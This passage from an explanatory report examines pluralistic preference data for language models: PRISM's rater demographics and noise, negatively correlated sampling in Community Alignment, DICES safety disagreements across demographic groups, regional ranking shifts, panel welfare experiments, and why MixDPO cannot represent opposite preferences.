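| Region of birth | US 338, Canada 50, Latin America and the Caribbean 146, UK 292, rest of Europe 313, Africa 118, Middle East 50, Asia 60, Australia and New Zealand 129 |
| Ethnicity | White 969, Black 122, Hispanic 121, Asian 95, mixed 68, Middle Eastern or Arab 14, Indigenous 8 |
| Religion | Non-religious 762, Christian 487, agnostic 71, Jewish 42, Muslim 31, spiritual 18, Buddhist 12, Hindu 5, Sikh 3 |
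| Gender | Male 757, female 718, non-binary 21 |
| Age | 18–24: 297, 25–34: 454, 35–44: 237, 45–54: 208, 55–64: 197, 65 and over: 106 |

These counts include the 104 people who completed only the survey, so slightly fewer people supplied ratings. People born in the US and the UK make up 42% of the total, so a micro average over PRISM leans heavily towards those two countries. About 59% of participants have a university degree.

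Some of PRISM's regional groups consist mostly of people born in one or two countries. Of the 50 participants born in the Middle East, 47 were born in Israel. Of the 118 born in Africa, 91 were born in South Africa, and of the 146 born in Latin America and the Caribbean, 132 were born in Mexico or Chile. A PRISM result for "the Middle East" therefore mostly describes Israelis who speak English and take online surveys.

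Small groups also have few comparisons between any two models. Participants compared a typical pair of models about 170 times in the opening turns. The 31 Muslim participants are about 2% of the total, so they would have supplied roughly four of those comparisons.

### Who raises which topics

Because raters wrote their own prompts, a group's scores depend partly on what its members chose to discuss. To see how much the groups' topics differed, Kirk and colleagues used software to sort the 8,011 opening prompts by meaning, which placed 68% of them in 22 topics. The largest topic was managing relationships, with 816 prompts. The researchers then estimated how the chance of raising each topic varied with gender, age, region of birth, ethnicity, religion and conversation type, holding the other factors constant.

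Topics differed greatly by conversation type. Raters brought up abortion in 142 controversy-guided conversations and 5 unguided ones, while recipes and cooking came up in 14 controversy-guided conversations and 317 unguided ones. Relationships, jobs and religion were typical of values-guided conversations.

Participants' identities were also related to the topics they raised, though less strongly. Of 638 estimated differences between identity groups, 73 were statistically significant at the 99% level, when chance alone would produce about six. Women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men. Older people asked more about elections and travel than the youngest group, and Black participants asked less about climate change than white participants. People born in the US wrote 42% of the prompts about abortion (66 of 158), although they were only 23% of participants.

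On average, identity and conversation type together explained about 3% of the variation in whether a prompt belonged to a given topic. Low figures are normal for rare yes-or-no outcomes, but this one still suggests that demographic characteristics are a poor guide to what any one person will ask. The effects of different characteristics can also be hard to separate. Participants born in the Middle East were much more likely to discuss the Israel–Palestine conflict, but nearly all of them were born in Israel and more than half are Jewish, so the difference could reflect country, religion or both.

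These differences can produce the composition problem. If a model answers questions about abortion badly, its average score will fall more among Americans than among other raters, even if everyone who asks about abortion is equally dissatisfied with the answers. Comparing groups within one conversation type helps, but Americans and Europeans may still choose different controversial subjects.

A stricter approach is to compare people who asked almost the same thing. The researchers found 273 sets of nearly identical prompts written by at least two people, with just over 1,000 prompts in total. In 84% of these sets, the people who wrote the prompts were at least as diverse as expected for a random sample of the same size. For example, 14 prompts asked whether God exists, half from religious participants and half from non-religious ones. However, many of the largest sets are only greetings,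 and people who ask the same question usually receive responses from different models. DICES, a dataset on the safety of chatbot conversations, avoids this problem by having many people rate the same conversation.

### What PRISM can support now

PRISM's raters are English-speaking internet users who take part in paid studies. About 99% of the text is in English, so a Chilean's ratings reflect how well a model served them in English, not Spanish. Payment may also have affected which responses people scored highly. Raters had to keep talking to the model they scored highest, and Kirk and colleagues could not rule out that some chose an offensive model because it would be more entertaining.

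The researchers told the models to keep responses to about 50 words, to reduce fatigue and stop length from influencing the scores. Many models did not follow this instruction, and the average response had 89 words, so length could still affect the ratings. A separate technical limit cut some responses off. Because the responses are short, PRISM provides little evidence about whether groups differ in what they want from a long report or complex work.

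Differences in how people use the sliders create a harder problem. In 44 cases, a rater happened to receive two or more identical responses to the same prompt. The scores for these responses differed by a median of 1 point and a mean of 5.8, so the researchers suggest treating scores within 5 to 10 points of each other as a tie. With a margin of 10, Marta's 81 and 74 would no longer count as a preference for A.

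Different people disagreed far more about identical responses. In 40 cases where several raters scored the same response to the same prompt, the gap between the highest and lowest scores averaged 35 points. Eight people scored a reply that only greeted them and offered help, and their scores ranged from 21 to 100. Their opinions of the greeting are unlikely to have differed that much. Some people probably use the slider more generously than others, and the other responses on the screen may also have influenced their scores.

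If a group gives every model low scores, its members may be strict raters or the models may all serve them badly. Kirk and colleagues point out that PRISM's data can't show which is true. A common correction adjusts each person's scores to the same average and spread. This removes the effect of strictness, but it would also hide a real problem that affected every model equally. Comparing responses within a conversation avoids the effect of strictness, because a strict rater can still rank A above B, but it shows only how the responses compare with each other. In hindsight, the researchers thought it might have been wiser to collect rankings, either instead of ratings or alongside them.

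The models date from 2023 and include GPT-4, Claude 2.1, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. The ratings are still useful for testing whether a reward model predicts some groups' choices better than others', because they record how particular people judged particular texts. Kirk and colleagues also used them to show that the choice of raters can change which model ranks highest. But the ratings can't be used to determine which of today's models serves a group best, or how people would rate behaviour that none of the 21 models displayed. For example, if every model avoided taking sides on abortion, raters had no opportunity to prefer a model that took a side.

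An evaluator who wants to know how a current model serves different groups has to collect new ratings but can build on PRISM's study design. Kirk and colleagues published every survey question, the instructions for raters and their analysis code.

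## Collecting comparisons on which groups can disagree

An evaluator who copies PRISM's design gets a varied pool of raters, but the data may still show no difference between groups that disagree, because raters can only choose among the responses they are shown. Wu and Bodhwani point out that a dataset can have diverse participants and still cover a narrow range of opinions. If members of two groups never judge the same item, it is also hard to tell whether a difference in their scores comes from the people or the items.

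### How opposite tastes can produce identical data

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, imagine a chatbot user who writes about struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith, and others would want a secular one. Suppose a rater's reward for a reply is

r = q + w·d

Here q is the quality of the writing, which everyone values equally, d is how religious the reply is, from 0 to 1, and w is how much the rater's group likes religious replies. Let w be +2 for one group and −2 for the other. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives these choices:

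| Reply A compared with reply B | Difference in q | Difference in d | Religious group choosing A | Secular group choosing A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Better written, equally secular | 1 | 0 | 73% | 73% |
| Better written, slightly more religious | 1 | 0.1 | 77% | 69% |
| Equally well written, much more religious | 0 | 1 | 88% | 12% |

In the first pair, d is the same for both replies, so w drops out of the difference in reward and the groups give identical data despite their opposite tastes. A reward model that had learned only writing quality would score 73% for each group, but would have no basis for choosing between a religious reply and a secular one.

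The groups do differ on the second pair, but only slightly. An evaluator would need about 500 independent comparisons from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. For the third pair, a few dozen would be plenty.

### How much models' responses vary

Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, tested whether real models' responses vary enough to show such differences. They used two dimensions that earlier researchers derived from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. The first runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational values, such as reason and openness to social change. The second runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which emphasise autonomy and diversity.

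The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples of 3,000 people each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for help with public speaking, and chose among four responses. For most prompts, two responses represented opposite ends of one of the two dimensions, one was balanced, and one was the default response of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. A secular-rational or self-expression choice counted as 1, a balanced one as 0.5 and a traditional or survival one as 0. Averaging these scores gave each person a position on both dimensions.

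The researchers then had 21 models answer the same prompts and used GPT-4o to judge which side of the balanced response each answer fell on. In English, nearly all the models gave answers that were secular-rational and self-expressive on average. People's positions centred on the middle of both dimensions and spread widely in every direction. Only 41% of people scored at least as high on both dimensions as the lowest-scoring models.

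That figure probably overstates the mismatch. It leaves out choices of the default response, because the default usually came from the secular-rational or self-expression end, which gave people two options there. But people chose the default often, from 35% of the time in India to 61% in the United States. When the researchers included these choices, people's positions moved towards self-expression, although many people in every country still leaned towards survival values.

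Most of the variation was within countries. The five countries' distributions looked much alike on these everyday prompts, so an evaluator who grouped people by country would have missed most of the disagreement. The language of the prompt affected some models more than country affected people. When prompted in Hindi, several models gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers.

### Negatively correlated sampling

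Developers usually generate candidate responses independently, for instance by giving a model the same prompt four times. If a model gives a traditional response 4% of the time, a set of four will include one only 15% of the time (1 − 0.96⁴). Drawing the four from different models doesn't help if they all rarely give traditional responses. In Zhang and colleagues' test, sets of four included a traditional response 15% of the time and a survival response 30% of the time, on average across models. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, did not reliably increase these figures.

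The remedy is to make the candidates depend on one another, so that including one response lowers the chance of including a similar one. Zhang and colleagues call this negatively correlated sampling, and a simple instruction is enough to do it:

1. The researchers give one model the user's prompt and ask for four responses that represent diverse values. They don't name any values.
2. The model writes the first response.
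3. It writes the second with the first already in its context. A near-copy would go against the instruction, so it becomes less likely. The third and fourth responses depend on the earlier ones in the same way.
4. Software splits the text and shows the rater four separate responses.

For the dataset they later collected, the researchers also asked for self-contained responses and banned openings that announce a perspective. Such openings might have led raters to judge the stated perspective rather than the response itself.

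Sets of four now included a traditional response 60% of the time and a survival response 53% of the time. The models could evidently already write such responses but rarely did by default.

To find out whether models learn more from such sets, the researchers built three datasets from PRISM's opening prompts. One had independent responses from Llama 3.3 70B, one had PRISM's original responses from 21 models, and one had negatively correlated responses from Llama 3.3 70B. GPT-4o took the place of a rater who always favours one value, and picked the preferred response in each set. The researchers then trained models on these choices and had GPT-4o judge whether the trained model's responses expressed the value more than the original model's did. A win rate of 50% means that the model learned nothing. These are the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with DPO, after a first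 round of training on the preferred responses:

| Value to learn | Independent, one model | PRISM's responses, 21 models | Negatively correlated, one model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |

The researchers tried four methods on two sizes of model. Negatively correlated responses gave the highest win rate in 31 of the 32 combinations of value, method and model size. The gain for secular-rational and self-expression values shows that the problem was a lack of contrast between candidates as well as a lack of traditional and survival responses. Even a rater who likes secular responses has little to choose between if all four candidates are equally secular.

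GPT-4o, rather than people, both picked the preferred responses and scored the trained models, so the win rates measure how well the models learned a consistent preference from the data, not whether people would like the responses. Zhang and colleagues consider their evidence that ordinary sampling fails stronger than their evidence for the remedy, which they tested on only two dimensions. People also disagree about other things, such as length and tone, and a request for diverse values may not produce responses that differ in those ways.

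Comparing negatively correlated responses shows what people would choose if they had the option, but users of a deployed model mostly see its default responses. Evaluators still need the model's ordinary output to measure how well it serves a group.

### The Community Alignment dataset

Zhang and colleagues used the method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 raters in the same five countries. About 66% of the comparisons are in French, Italian, Portuguese or Hindi, and the rest are in English. The median rater held 26 conversations, compared with 6 in PRISM, and having more conversations per rater makes it easier to identify value groups from raters' choices. Raters also explained their choice in writing for 44% of comparisons.

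In the first turn of each conversation, raters saw three negatively correlated responses and one default response, all from Llama 3.3 70B. In later turns, all four were negatively correlated.

The raters are less representative than the people in the survey. They came through a data-labelling company and needed some English to read the instructions. In India, 69% of them were men. Raters over 55 often needed help by video call to use the software. The researchers therefore marked a subset of 2,215 people who roughly match each country's mix of age, gender and ethnicity, but they could not balance it for education.

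### DICES and many raters per conversation

Varied responses are of limited use for comparing groups if only one person rates each response. Most labelling projects use three to five raters per item, which is enough for a majority vote but too few to compare groups. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) used a much larger, varied group of raters. The raters judged a chatbot's last reply in conversations where people had tried to provoke it into saying something unsafe.

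| | DICES-350 | DICES-990 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conversations | 350 | 990 |
| Raters | 123, all in the United States | 173, in the United States and India |
| Ratings per conversation | 123 | 60–70 |
| Who rates what | Everyone rates every conversation | Each rater sees part of the set |

Raters answered detailed questions (16 in DICES-350) about harm, bias, misinformation and political content. If a rater answered "unsafe" to any question, their overall verdict was unsafe. Aroyo and colleagues count about 2.4 million answers in total in the final version of their paper. They excluded 19 of the 123 raters in DICES-350 for careless work, such as giving every conversation the same label, which left 104.

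One conversation shows why the number of raters matters. A user suggested looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot replied cheerfully that it would be there when the user got back. In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023), 61 of the 104 raters called this unsafe, including 70% of the 23 Black raters but only 36% of the 25 white raters. The usual procedure could not have detected this difference, because five raters chosen at random from the 104 would include about one Black rater and one white rater.

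A safety specialist also labelled each conversation in DICES-350, and five others checked the label. This label differed from the raters' majority verdict in 34% of conversations. In nearly all of these, the specialist considered the conversation unsafe and most raters considered it safe.

Everyone in DICES-350 judged the same conversations, so researchers can compare agreement within and across groups. In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) divided the agreement among a group's members by their agreement with everyone else. A ratio above 1 means that members agree more with one another than with outsiders. To see which ratios could be due to chance, they repeatedly shuffled the demographic profiles among the raters and recalculated the ratios.

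| Group in DICES-350 | Raters | Ratio | Significant at 5%? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Men | 47 | 1.07 | No |
| Women | 57 | 0.92 | No |
| Latine raters | 22 | 1.14 | Yes |
| White raters | 25 | 0.91 | No |
| White men | 9 | 1.26 | Yes |
| White women | 16 | 0.75 | Yes |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.54 | Yes |

Neither gender nor age mattered on its own, but combinations of race and gender did. White men agreed with one another more often than usual and white women less often, and grouping them together hid both patterns. But the groups are tiny. The result for white men, the only ratio in the table that remained significant after correcting for the number of tests, is based on nine people.

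Homan and colleagues analysed both parts of DICES together, with 252 raters, and also found clearer differences for combinations of race and gender than for either alone. South Asian women were more likely than white raters to consider a conversation unsafe, while East Asian women were about half as likely as white men. The two analyses differ on age. Homan and colleagues report a strong effect, but their paper is inconsistent about whether younger or older raters are stricter.

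DICES raters judged the safety of one reply per conversation rather than comparing replies, so the data can show that two groups disagree about a reply but not which alternative either would have preferred. The conversations were also deliberately provocative, so disagreement about them may be a poor guide to disagreement about ordinary requests.

### Free prompts or shared prompts

PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, so the data show what people chose to ask, but two groups rarely judged the same thing. In DICES, raters judged the same 350 conversations, so differences in topic can't explain a gap between two groups. However, none of the raters had started those conversations, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that people may apply different standards to answers they didn't ask for. Someone planning a funeral, for example, will probably read a reply about grief more closely than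 a paid rater does.

Shared prompts also require more verdicts per topic. The 104 reliable raters in DICES-350 supplied 36,400 verdicts. At five per conversation, that many verdicts would have covered 7,280 conversations instead of 350. Homan and colleagues nevertheless advise projects with little money to have each rater judge fewer items so that each item gets more raters.

Annotators don't all have to judge every item. D3, a dataset of 4,554 social media comments that Prabhakaran and colleagues also analysed, divides its comments into batches of 35. About 24 people judge each comment, with at least three from each of eight world regions. Three people are too few to compare regions on a single comment, but differences between regions can become detectable across thousands of comments. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) describes another way to save effort, in which software chooses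 whom to ask and what to ask them, based on how much information the answers are likely to add.

In Community Alignment, raters began with prompts that the researchers had prepared, then wrote their own. At least ten people judged the same responses to each of 2,582 prompts, so an analyst can use these to compare groups. The analyst can also use the raters' own prompts to see what each group asks about.

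However, the researchers generated the shared prompts with Llama 3.3 70B and told it to avoid politics, human rights, misinformation, and physical and mental health. This leaves a serious gap, because groups are especially likely to disagree on those subjects. In Community Alignment, these subjects come up mainly in the prompts that raters wrote themselves, where the groups' answers are hardest to compare.

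## How the choice of raters changes the winning model

PRISM's raters wrote all their own prompts, so comparing its groups raises the same difficulty. Kirk and colleagues reduced it by ranking whole models instead of individual responses, assuming that a model answers similar prompts in similar ways. In one experiment, they tested how the ranking changes with the raters. In another, they had one group of raters pick a model and measured how well that choice suited everyone else. The models are old, so the rankings are now useful only for showing how results depend on the raters.

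### From comparisons to a ranking

The analysis used only opening turns from PRISM's balanced subset of 1,246 people and 6,669 conversations, so that groups couldn't differ in their mix of conversation types. The scores yield about 35,000 comparisons, or 168 for a typical pair of models. Two scores within 5 points of each other counted as a tie, and each model got one win.

They then turned the comparisons into a ranking with a random walk, the idea behind Google's early method of ranking web pages:

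1. The walk starts at any model, which becomes the current favourite.
2. It picks one of the other 20 models at random as a challenger.
3. It moves to the challenger with a probability equal to the challenger's share of wins against the current favourite. Otherwise it stays where it is.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 indefinitely.

A model's score is the share of time the walk spends at it in the long run, which doesn't depend on where the walk starts. Suppose raters prefer model A to B 60% of the time, A to C 75% and B to C 60%. When the walk is at B, A is the challenger half the time, and the walk then moves to A with 60% probability, so 30% of steps from B lead to A. Only 20% of steps from A lead to B. The resulting scores are 50% for A, 31% for B and 19% for C. A win over a strong model adds more to a score than a win over a weak one, because the walk is at strong models more often.

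Kirk and colleagues chose this method partly because Elo ratings depend on the order in which results arrive. Other methods, including average win rate and mean score, gave similar rankings, differing mostly in the middle ranks. Cohere's Command came first overall, PaLM 2 second, GPT-4 Turbo fifth and GPT-4 ninth.

### Regional shifts and chance

The researchers recalculated the ranking for raters born in each of seven regions. They single out three shifts:

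| Model | Overall rank | Region of birth | Rank in that region | Participants born there | Approximate comparisons per pair of models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PaLM 2 | 2 | United States | 6 | 338 | 38 |
| Llama 2 7B | 7 | Asia | 14 | 60 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 14 | Africa | 7 | 118 | 13 |

The last column assumes that each region supplied comparisons in proportion to its share of participants. The chart published by Kirk and colleagues also shows Guanaco 33B rising from 15th to 7th in one region. Command, the overall winner, falls as low as fifth, so it would have lost if only the region that ranked it fifth had voted.

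To see how much rankings vary by chance, the researchers ranked the models using 100 people drawn at random from the whole subset, and repeated this 1,000 times. These samples had no regional differences, yet the order changed considerably, especially in the middle. The top ten models had fairly similar scores. A sample of 100 people gives about 14 comparisons per pair of models. With only ten people, almost any model could rank near the top.

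The regional rankings were not resampled this way, so the shifts have no margin of error. The number of raters is a rough guide to their reliability. Llama 2 7B's fall in Asia is the least certain, because two equally good models would split seven comparisons 5–2 or more unevenly about 45% of the time. A model's rank depends on 20 such pairs, which evens out some of the noise, but the Asian group is only about half the size of the random samples. The African group, where Mistral 7B rose, is about the same size as those samples.

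PaLM 2's fall among Americans has the most data behind it, but it could still be due to chance. If the top ten models were exactly tied, the one in second place would fall at least four places in half of all new samples. They are not exactly tied, so the real probability is lower, but the ranks alone don't show how much lower. There are also 147 possible shifts across 21 models and seven regions, and the largest would look impressive even if region made no difference.

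An evaluator could test this by drawing random groups of the same size as each region and counting how often their largest shift matches the one observed. Without such a test, it is unclear whether any of the three shifts is larger than chance would produce.

Differences in topic could also explain some of the shifts. Kirk and colleagues checked this for gender by comparing men's and women's scores for the same model on the same topic. The scores still differed, but many combinations of model and topic had only a few raters.

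The evidence is better for conversation type. Zephyr 7B, fourth overall, did well on controversial subjects but dropped to ninth in unguided conversations. Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern and ranged from 6th to 13th. Each conversation type has about 56 comparisons per pair of models, more than any region. The same 1,246 people supplied the comparisons for all three types, so a change of raters can't explain these shifts. Changing the prompts may therefore change the ranking as much as changing the raters.

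The raters and their prompts both differed when the researchers compared PRISM with votes from LMArena, then called Chatbot Arena. For the 14 models in both datasets, they drew equal numbers of comparisons from each and resampled them 1,000 times. GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM than in LMArena, and Zephyr 7B did significantly better. LMArena's users asked more about programming and were probably more familiar with language models, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the raters from the effect of their prompts.

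Style also affected PRISM's scores. With other features held constant, responses scored about 3 points higher when they were 100 characters longer, and 7 points higher when they included a numbered or bulleted list. Refusals scored 9 points lower. Together, the measured features explained only 6% of the variation in scores.

Sampling noise is still a problem for rankings of newer models. In 2026, MIT News reported that Tamara Broderick and her students warn that noise, user error or an outlier could decide which model comes first. They suggest asking voters how confident they are in each vote.

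### Letting one group choose for everyone

In the second experiment, a panel of raters picks its favourite model, which everyone then has to use. Kirk and colleagues define welfare as how well the chosen model matches a population's preferences. They used PRISM's census-matched samples from the United States and the United Kingdom.

For the United States, they drew panels of 10, 20, 50 and 100 people from the whole sample, and panels of 100 from men only, white people only and people aged 45 or over. They then measured welfare for the whole US sample and for three groups that these restricted panels left out: people who are not men, people who are not white, and people under 45. There were two measures:

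- **Mean rating** is a model's average score from 1 to 100. The researchers averaged each person's scores for the model first, so a person who saw it twice counts once.
- **Mean choice** is the share of conversations in which a person gave the model the top score, out of those in which it appeared, averaged across people.

The panel picked the model with the highest value on the same measure. Each draw produces a different panel, so the winning model can change, and so can the welfare of everyone else. Repeating the draw many times gives a range of outcomes for each type of panel.

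To compare these ranges, the researchers used first-order stochastic dominance. One type of panel dominates another if, whatever minimum score someone sets, it is at least as likely to reach it, and for some minimum it is more likely. Here are three invented panels:

| | Chance of a model scoring at least 66 | At least 70 | At least 72 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Panel X | 100% | 90% | 60% |
| Panel Y | 100% | 80% | 40% |
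| Panel Z | 100% | 70% | 70% |

X dominates Y, so anyone who wants a higher score should prefer X. X has a higher average than Z (70.8 against 70.2), but neither dominates the other, because Z is more likely to reach 72 and less likely to reach 70. Dominance is therefore a stricter test than comparing averages, and someone who cared only about reaching 72 would choose Z despite its lower average.

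### When the average improves and a group loses

Panels of 100 white people appeared to dominate representative panels of 100 for the US sample as a whole, but the all-white panels gave worse results for people who are not white. An evaluator who looked only at the overall mean rating would have chosen the all-white panel and missed the worse results for this group.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose 70% of a population is white, and the candidates are two models, P and Q:

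| Mean rating | White people | Everyone else | Whole population |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model P | 74 | 62 | 70.4 |
| Model Q | 71 | 68 | 70.1 |

An all-white panel always picks P, while a representative panel is nearly indifferent and might pick P 60% of the time. Compared with the representative panel, the all-white panel raises the population's expected rating by about 0.1 points but lowers the expected rating among people who are not white by 2.4 points. Here the choice of panel causes the dilution problem again. PRISM's US sample overrepresents white people, which tilts its average even further towards their preferences.

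Panels of men gave a different result. Representative panels dominated panels of men both for people who are not men and for the whole sample. Men are only about half of the population, so everyone else's loss was enough to visibly lower the average. An average is most likely to hide a loss to people outside the panel's group when that group is a large majority.

The chance of picking a worse model for the US sample also rose as panels shrank from 100 people to 10, though nearly every type of panel had some chance of picking the best one. A panel can therefore pick a worse model because it is unrepresentative or simply because it is small.

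The results were similar in the UK sample and when the researchers used mean choice, which doesn't depend on how generously people use the slider. The average participant rated only 14 of the 21 models, so the researchers also estimated the missing ratings from the existing ones and again got similar results.

Even with these checks, the same people's ratings were used both to choose the model and to measure welfare. A representative panel includes some people who are not white, so chance variation in their ratings affects both the panel's choice and their measured welfare. Their ratings don't affect an all-white panel's choice, so they could appear to lose from exclusion even if the groups had identical tastes. Using half the participants to choose the model and the other half to measure welfare would remove this bias. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that some of the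 differences may reflect noise in small samples. They also point out that groups may choose different models because they talk about different things, rather than because they want different responses.

The best model for the US sample had a mean choice of 45%. This is a strong result, since picking at random among four responses would give 25%. Still, a rater who saw the model beside three randomly chosen ones would usually score one of the others highest, and Kirk and colleagues conclude that no single model should be expected to suit everyone. If raters preferred a model to each of its rivals 70% of the time, the natural extension of the Bradley–Terry model to four options would put it first in about 44% of conversations. This could happen even if everyone had the same tastes and the quality of responses varied from prompt to prompt. The 45% figure therefore doesn't measure how much of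 the variation in raters' choices comes from differences between people.

### From choosing a model to training one

The panels could choose only among 21 finished models. Training might produce a model that suits both white people and others, even if none of the 21 does. A group's loss in this experiment is therefore a poor estimate of what it would lose if a model were trained on another group's feedback. Kirk and colleagues describe a better experiment but did not run it. Researchers would train models on feedback from different groups, such as 100 American men, and measure how well each model suits other people, such as American women.

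Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, ran the training half of this experiment. They used DPO to train versions of Llama on PRISM comparisons from three sets of raters: all 1,394 with usable data, the 230 in PRISM's US census subset, and a panel of 145. They drew the panel by lottery under quotas that matched US adults on seven characteristics, including age, ethnicity and religion. A fourth version used everyone's comparisons but weighted each rater by their chance of being in such a panel.

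GPT-5.2 then judged the models' answers against 75 principles from a project in which about 1,000 US adults proposed and voted on rules for AI. With the largest Llama model (8 billion parameters), the panel version beat the version trained on all raters in 61.8% of comparisons and beat the census version in 57.6%.

Better representation may explain only part of that lead. Averaged over all possible panels, panel training has the same objective as weighted training, yet the weighted model beat the unweighted one only 52% of the time. The panel model also made about 20 passes through its smaller dataset, compared with two through the full dataset. When Sana and colleagues retrained it for fewer steps, the order of the models stayed the same and the gaps narrowed slightly. But they trained on only one panel, so another draw of 145 people might have given a different result. Only 56 of the 145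 participated from the United States.

No members of the public judged the trained models' answers. Sana and colleagues also report no results by subgroup, so the answers may have become worse for some groups.

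## The test of averaged preference margins

Imai and colleagues trained on everyone's comparisons and split the scores by group, whereas Sana and colleagues varied whose feedback went into training but scored the results only overall. Imai and colleagues conclude that aggregate metrics can mask differences between subgroups, and they propose MixDPO, a training method meant to preserve smaller groups' preferences.

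To test for masking, the researchers trained two copies of Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta, one on PRISM and the other on the English part of Community Alignment. Each copy had supervised training on its dataset, then one pass of DPO over about 55,000 comparisons with β set to 0.1. They then drew 425 held-out examples from each dataset and calculated the mean preference margin for raters at each level of education.

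The means varied widely. In both datasets, the less represented education groups tended to fall below both the micro and macro averages. Imai and colleagues describe this as degraded alignment that the micro average understates because these groups supply few comparisons.

### What the education margins can show

A group that makes up 2% of 425 examples has about 8 comparisons. If individual margins have a standard deviation of 20, the mean of all 425 has a standard error of about 1, but the mean of 8 has a standard error of about 7, so the small group's mean could easily be 7 points too high or too low. Imai and colleagues calculated bootstrap intervals for their win rates but not for the education margins. Their chart uses larger markers for larger groups, so readers can see which means are less reliable but not how large the errors might be.

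Noise raises small groups' results about as often as it lowers them, so a consistent shortfall would still suggest a real difference. But with three small groups, chance alone would put all three below the average about one time in eight. Finding the same tendency in two datasets makes chance a less likely explanation. Still, it is only a tendency, and the analysis of masking covers only education.

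Raters' own inconsistency adds to the noise. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) identifies 44 cases in which a PRISM rater scored identical responses from the same model to the same prompt 15 to 90 points apart. The search covered only large differences, so it doesn't show how common they are. In a group with eight comparisons, a single reversed choice that turns a margin of +20 into −20 lowers the group's mean by 5 points.

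Response length could also produce a gap between groups, because Imai and colleagues don't adjust the margins for it. If the model gives each token a log-probability of −2 on average, making the preferred response 10 tokens longer than the rejected one lowers the margin by 20.

The 128-token limit on each example, of which the prompt could use up to 64, complicates this. The researchers mention no separate limit for evaluation. A full-length prompt leaves 64 tokens for the response, or about 50 English words, and the average PRISM response has 89. If the limit cuts both responses to the same length, it removes the length effect but also everything after the cut. Two responses to a question about abortion, for example, may open with the same neutral background and differ only in how they end. In later turns, 64 tokens also can't hold much of the earlier conversation. The limit may affect some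 groups more than others, depending on how long their prompts are and whether they judge responses by the opening or the conclusion.

Differences in topic or country between the education groups could also explain part of the gap.

A larger problem is that the margins come from a single point in time. Imai and colleagues argue that training with a fixed β can cause regressions for underrepresented groups that an average then hides. A regression is a fall, and measuring one requires the margin before training. Here are two invented groups:

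| | Mean margin before DPO | Mean margin after DPO | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group A | −9 | −4 | +5 |
| Group B | +8 | +6 | −2 |

Training helped group A and harmed group B, but group A has the lower margin after training. A chart of the margins after DPO would suggest that training had the opposite effects.

DPO tends to preserve what a model learned earlier. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave models different political leanings by training them on survey answers typical of Democrats or Republicans. When they then applied DPO with equal numbers of answers from each party, the models stayed close to where they had started. A second round of supervised training on balanced data, by contrast, removed the leaning. DPO's loss counts only the change from the reference model, and Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) see a critical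 tension in this dependence in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*. The low margins that Imai and colleagues found could therefore date from Llama's original training or from the supervised stage. To tell which, they would need each group's margin in the original model, after the supervised stage and after DPO.

The education results show that one average can hide very different group means in a sample. They don't show that DPO made any group worse off, or that the same groups would have the lowest means in another sample.

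### How MixDPO works

In DPO, β controls how strongly the probability of a choice responds to a difference in reward. MixDPO treats β as a positive random variable, so that some comparisons reflect strong preferences and others weak ones. The idea comes from mixed logit models, which economists use to study choices such as how to travel to work, where people differ in how much a higher fare deters them.

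Write Δr for the change, since the reference model, in the log-probability of the chosen response minus the same change for the rejected response. The two losses for a comparison are

DPO: −log σ(βΔr)

MixDPO: −log E[σ(βΔr)]

E stands for the average over the distribution of β. Imai and colleagues tried a lognormal distribution, estimating the average from 16 random draws at each update, and a gamma distribution, for which they derived an exact formula. Training adjusts the distribution's two parameters along with the language model. It takes about 2% longer than DPO with the lognormal distribution and 10% longer with the gamma distribution.

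The table below compares DPO at β = 0.1 with the gamma version at its starting values (shape 2, rate 16.7). The pull is how fast the loss falls as Δr rises, so it measures how strongly a comparison pushes the model towards the rater's choice.

| Δr | Probability of the rater's choice, DPO | Probability, MixDPO | Pull, DPO | Pull, MixDPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +20 | 88% | 85% | 0.012 | 0.009 |
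| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.050 | 0.060 |
| −20 | 12% | 15% | 0.088 | 0.050 |
| −50 | 1% | 5% | 0.099 | 0.029 |

Imai and colleagues chose starting values to match DPO's β of 0.1, but this gamma distribution and the lognormal both have a mean of 0.12. Their method therefore differs slightly from DPO in average β as well as in spread.

### Why MixDPO can't represent opposite preferences

For the same reward difference Δr, DPO and MixDPO always favour the same response. Because β is positive, σ(βΔr) is above one half exactly when Δr is above zero, so every value of β favours the response with the higher reward. MixDPO averages these probabilities over whatever distribution of β it learns, and an average of numbers above one half is also above one half.

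In the job-screening example, MixDPO would therefore favour the efficiency response, just as DPO does, and fail the smaller group in the same way.

Imai and colleagues acknowledge this in their discussion of limitations, saying that they model how strongly raters respond to a shared idea of quality, not disagreement about what quality is. Mixed logit models in economics can avoid this restriction by giving each feature its own coefficient, which can be positive for some people and negative for others. For example, some people may like religious replies to someone who is grieving, while others dislike them. A model with several types of rater, each with its own reward, could also represent opposite preferences. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes extensions of DPO that work this way.

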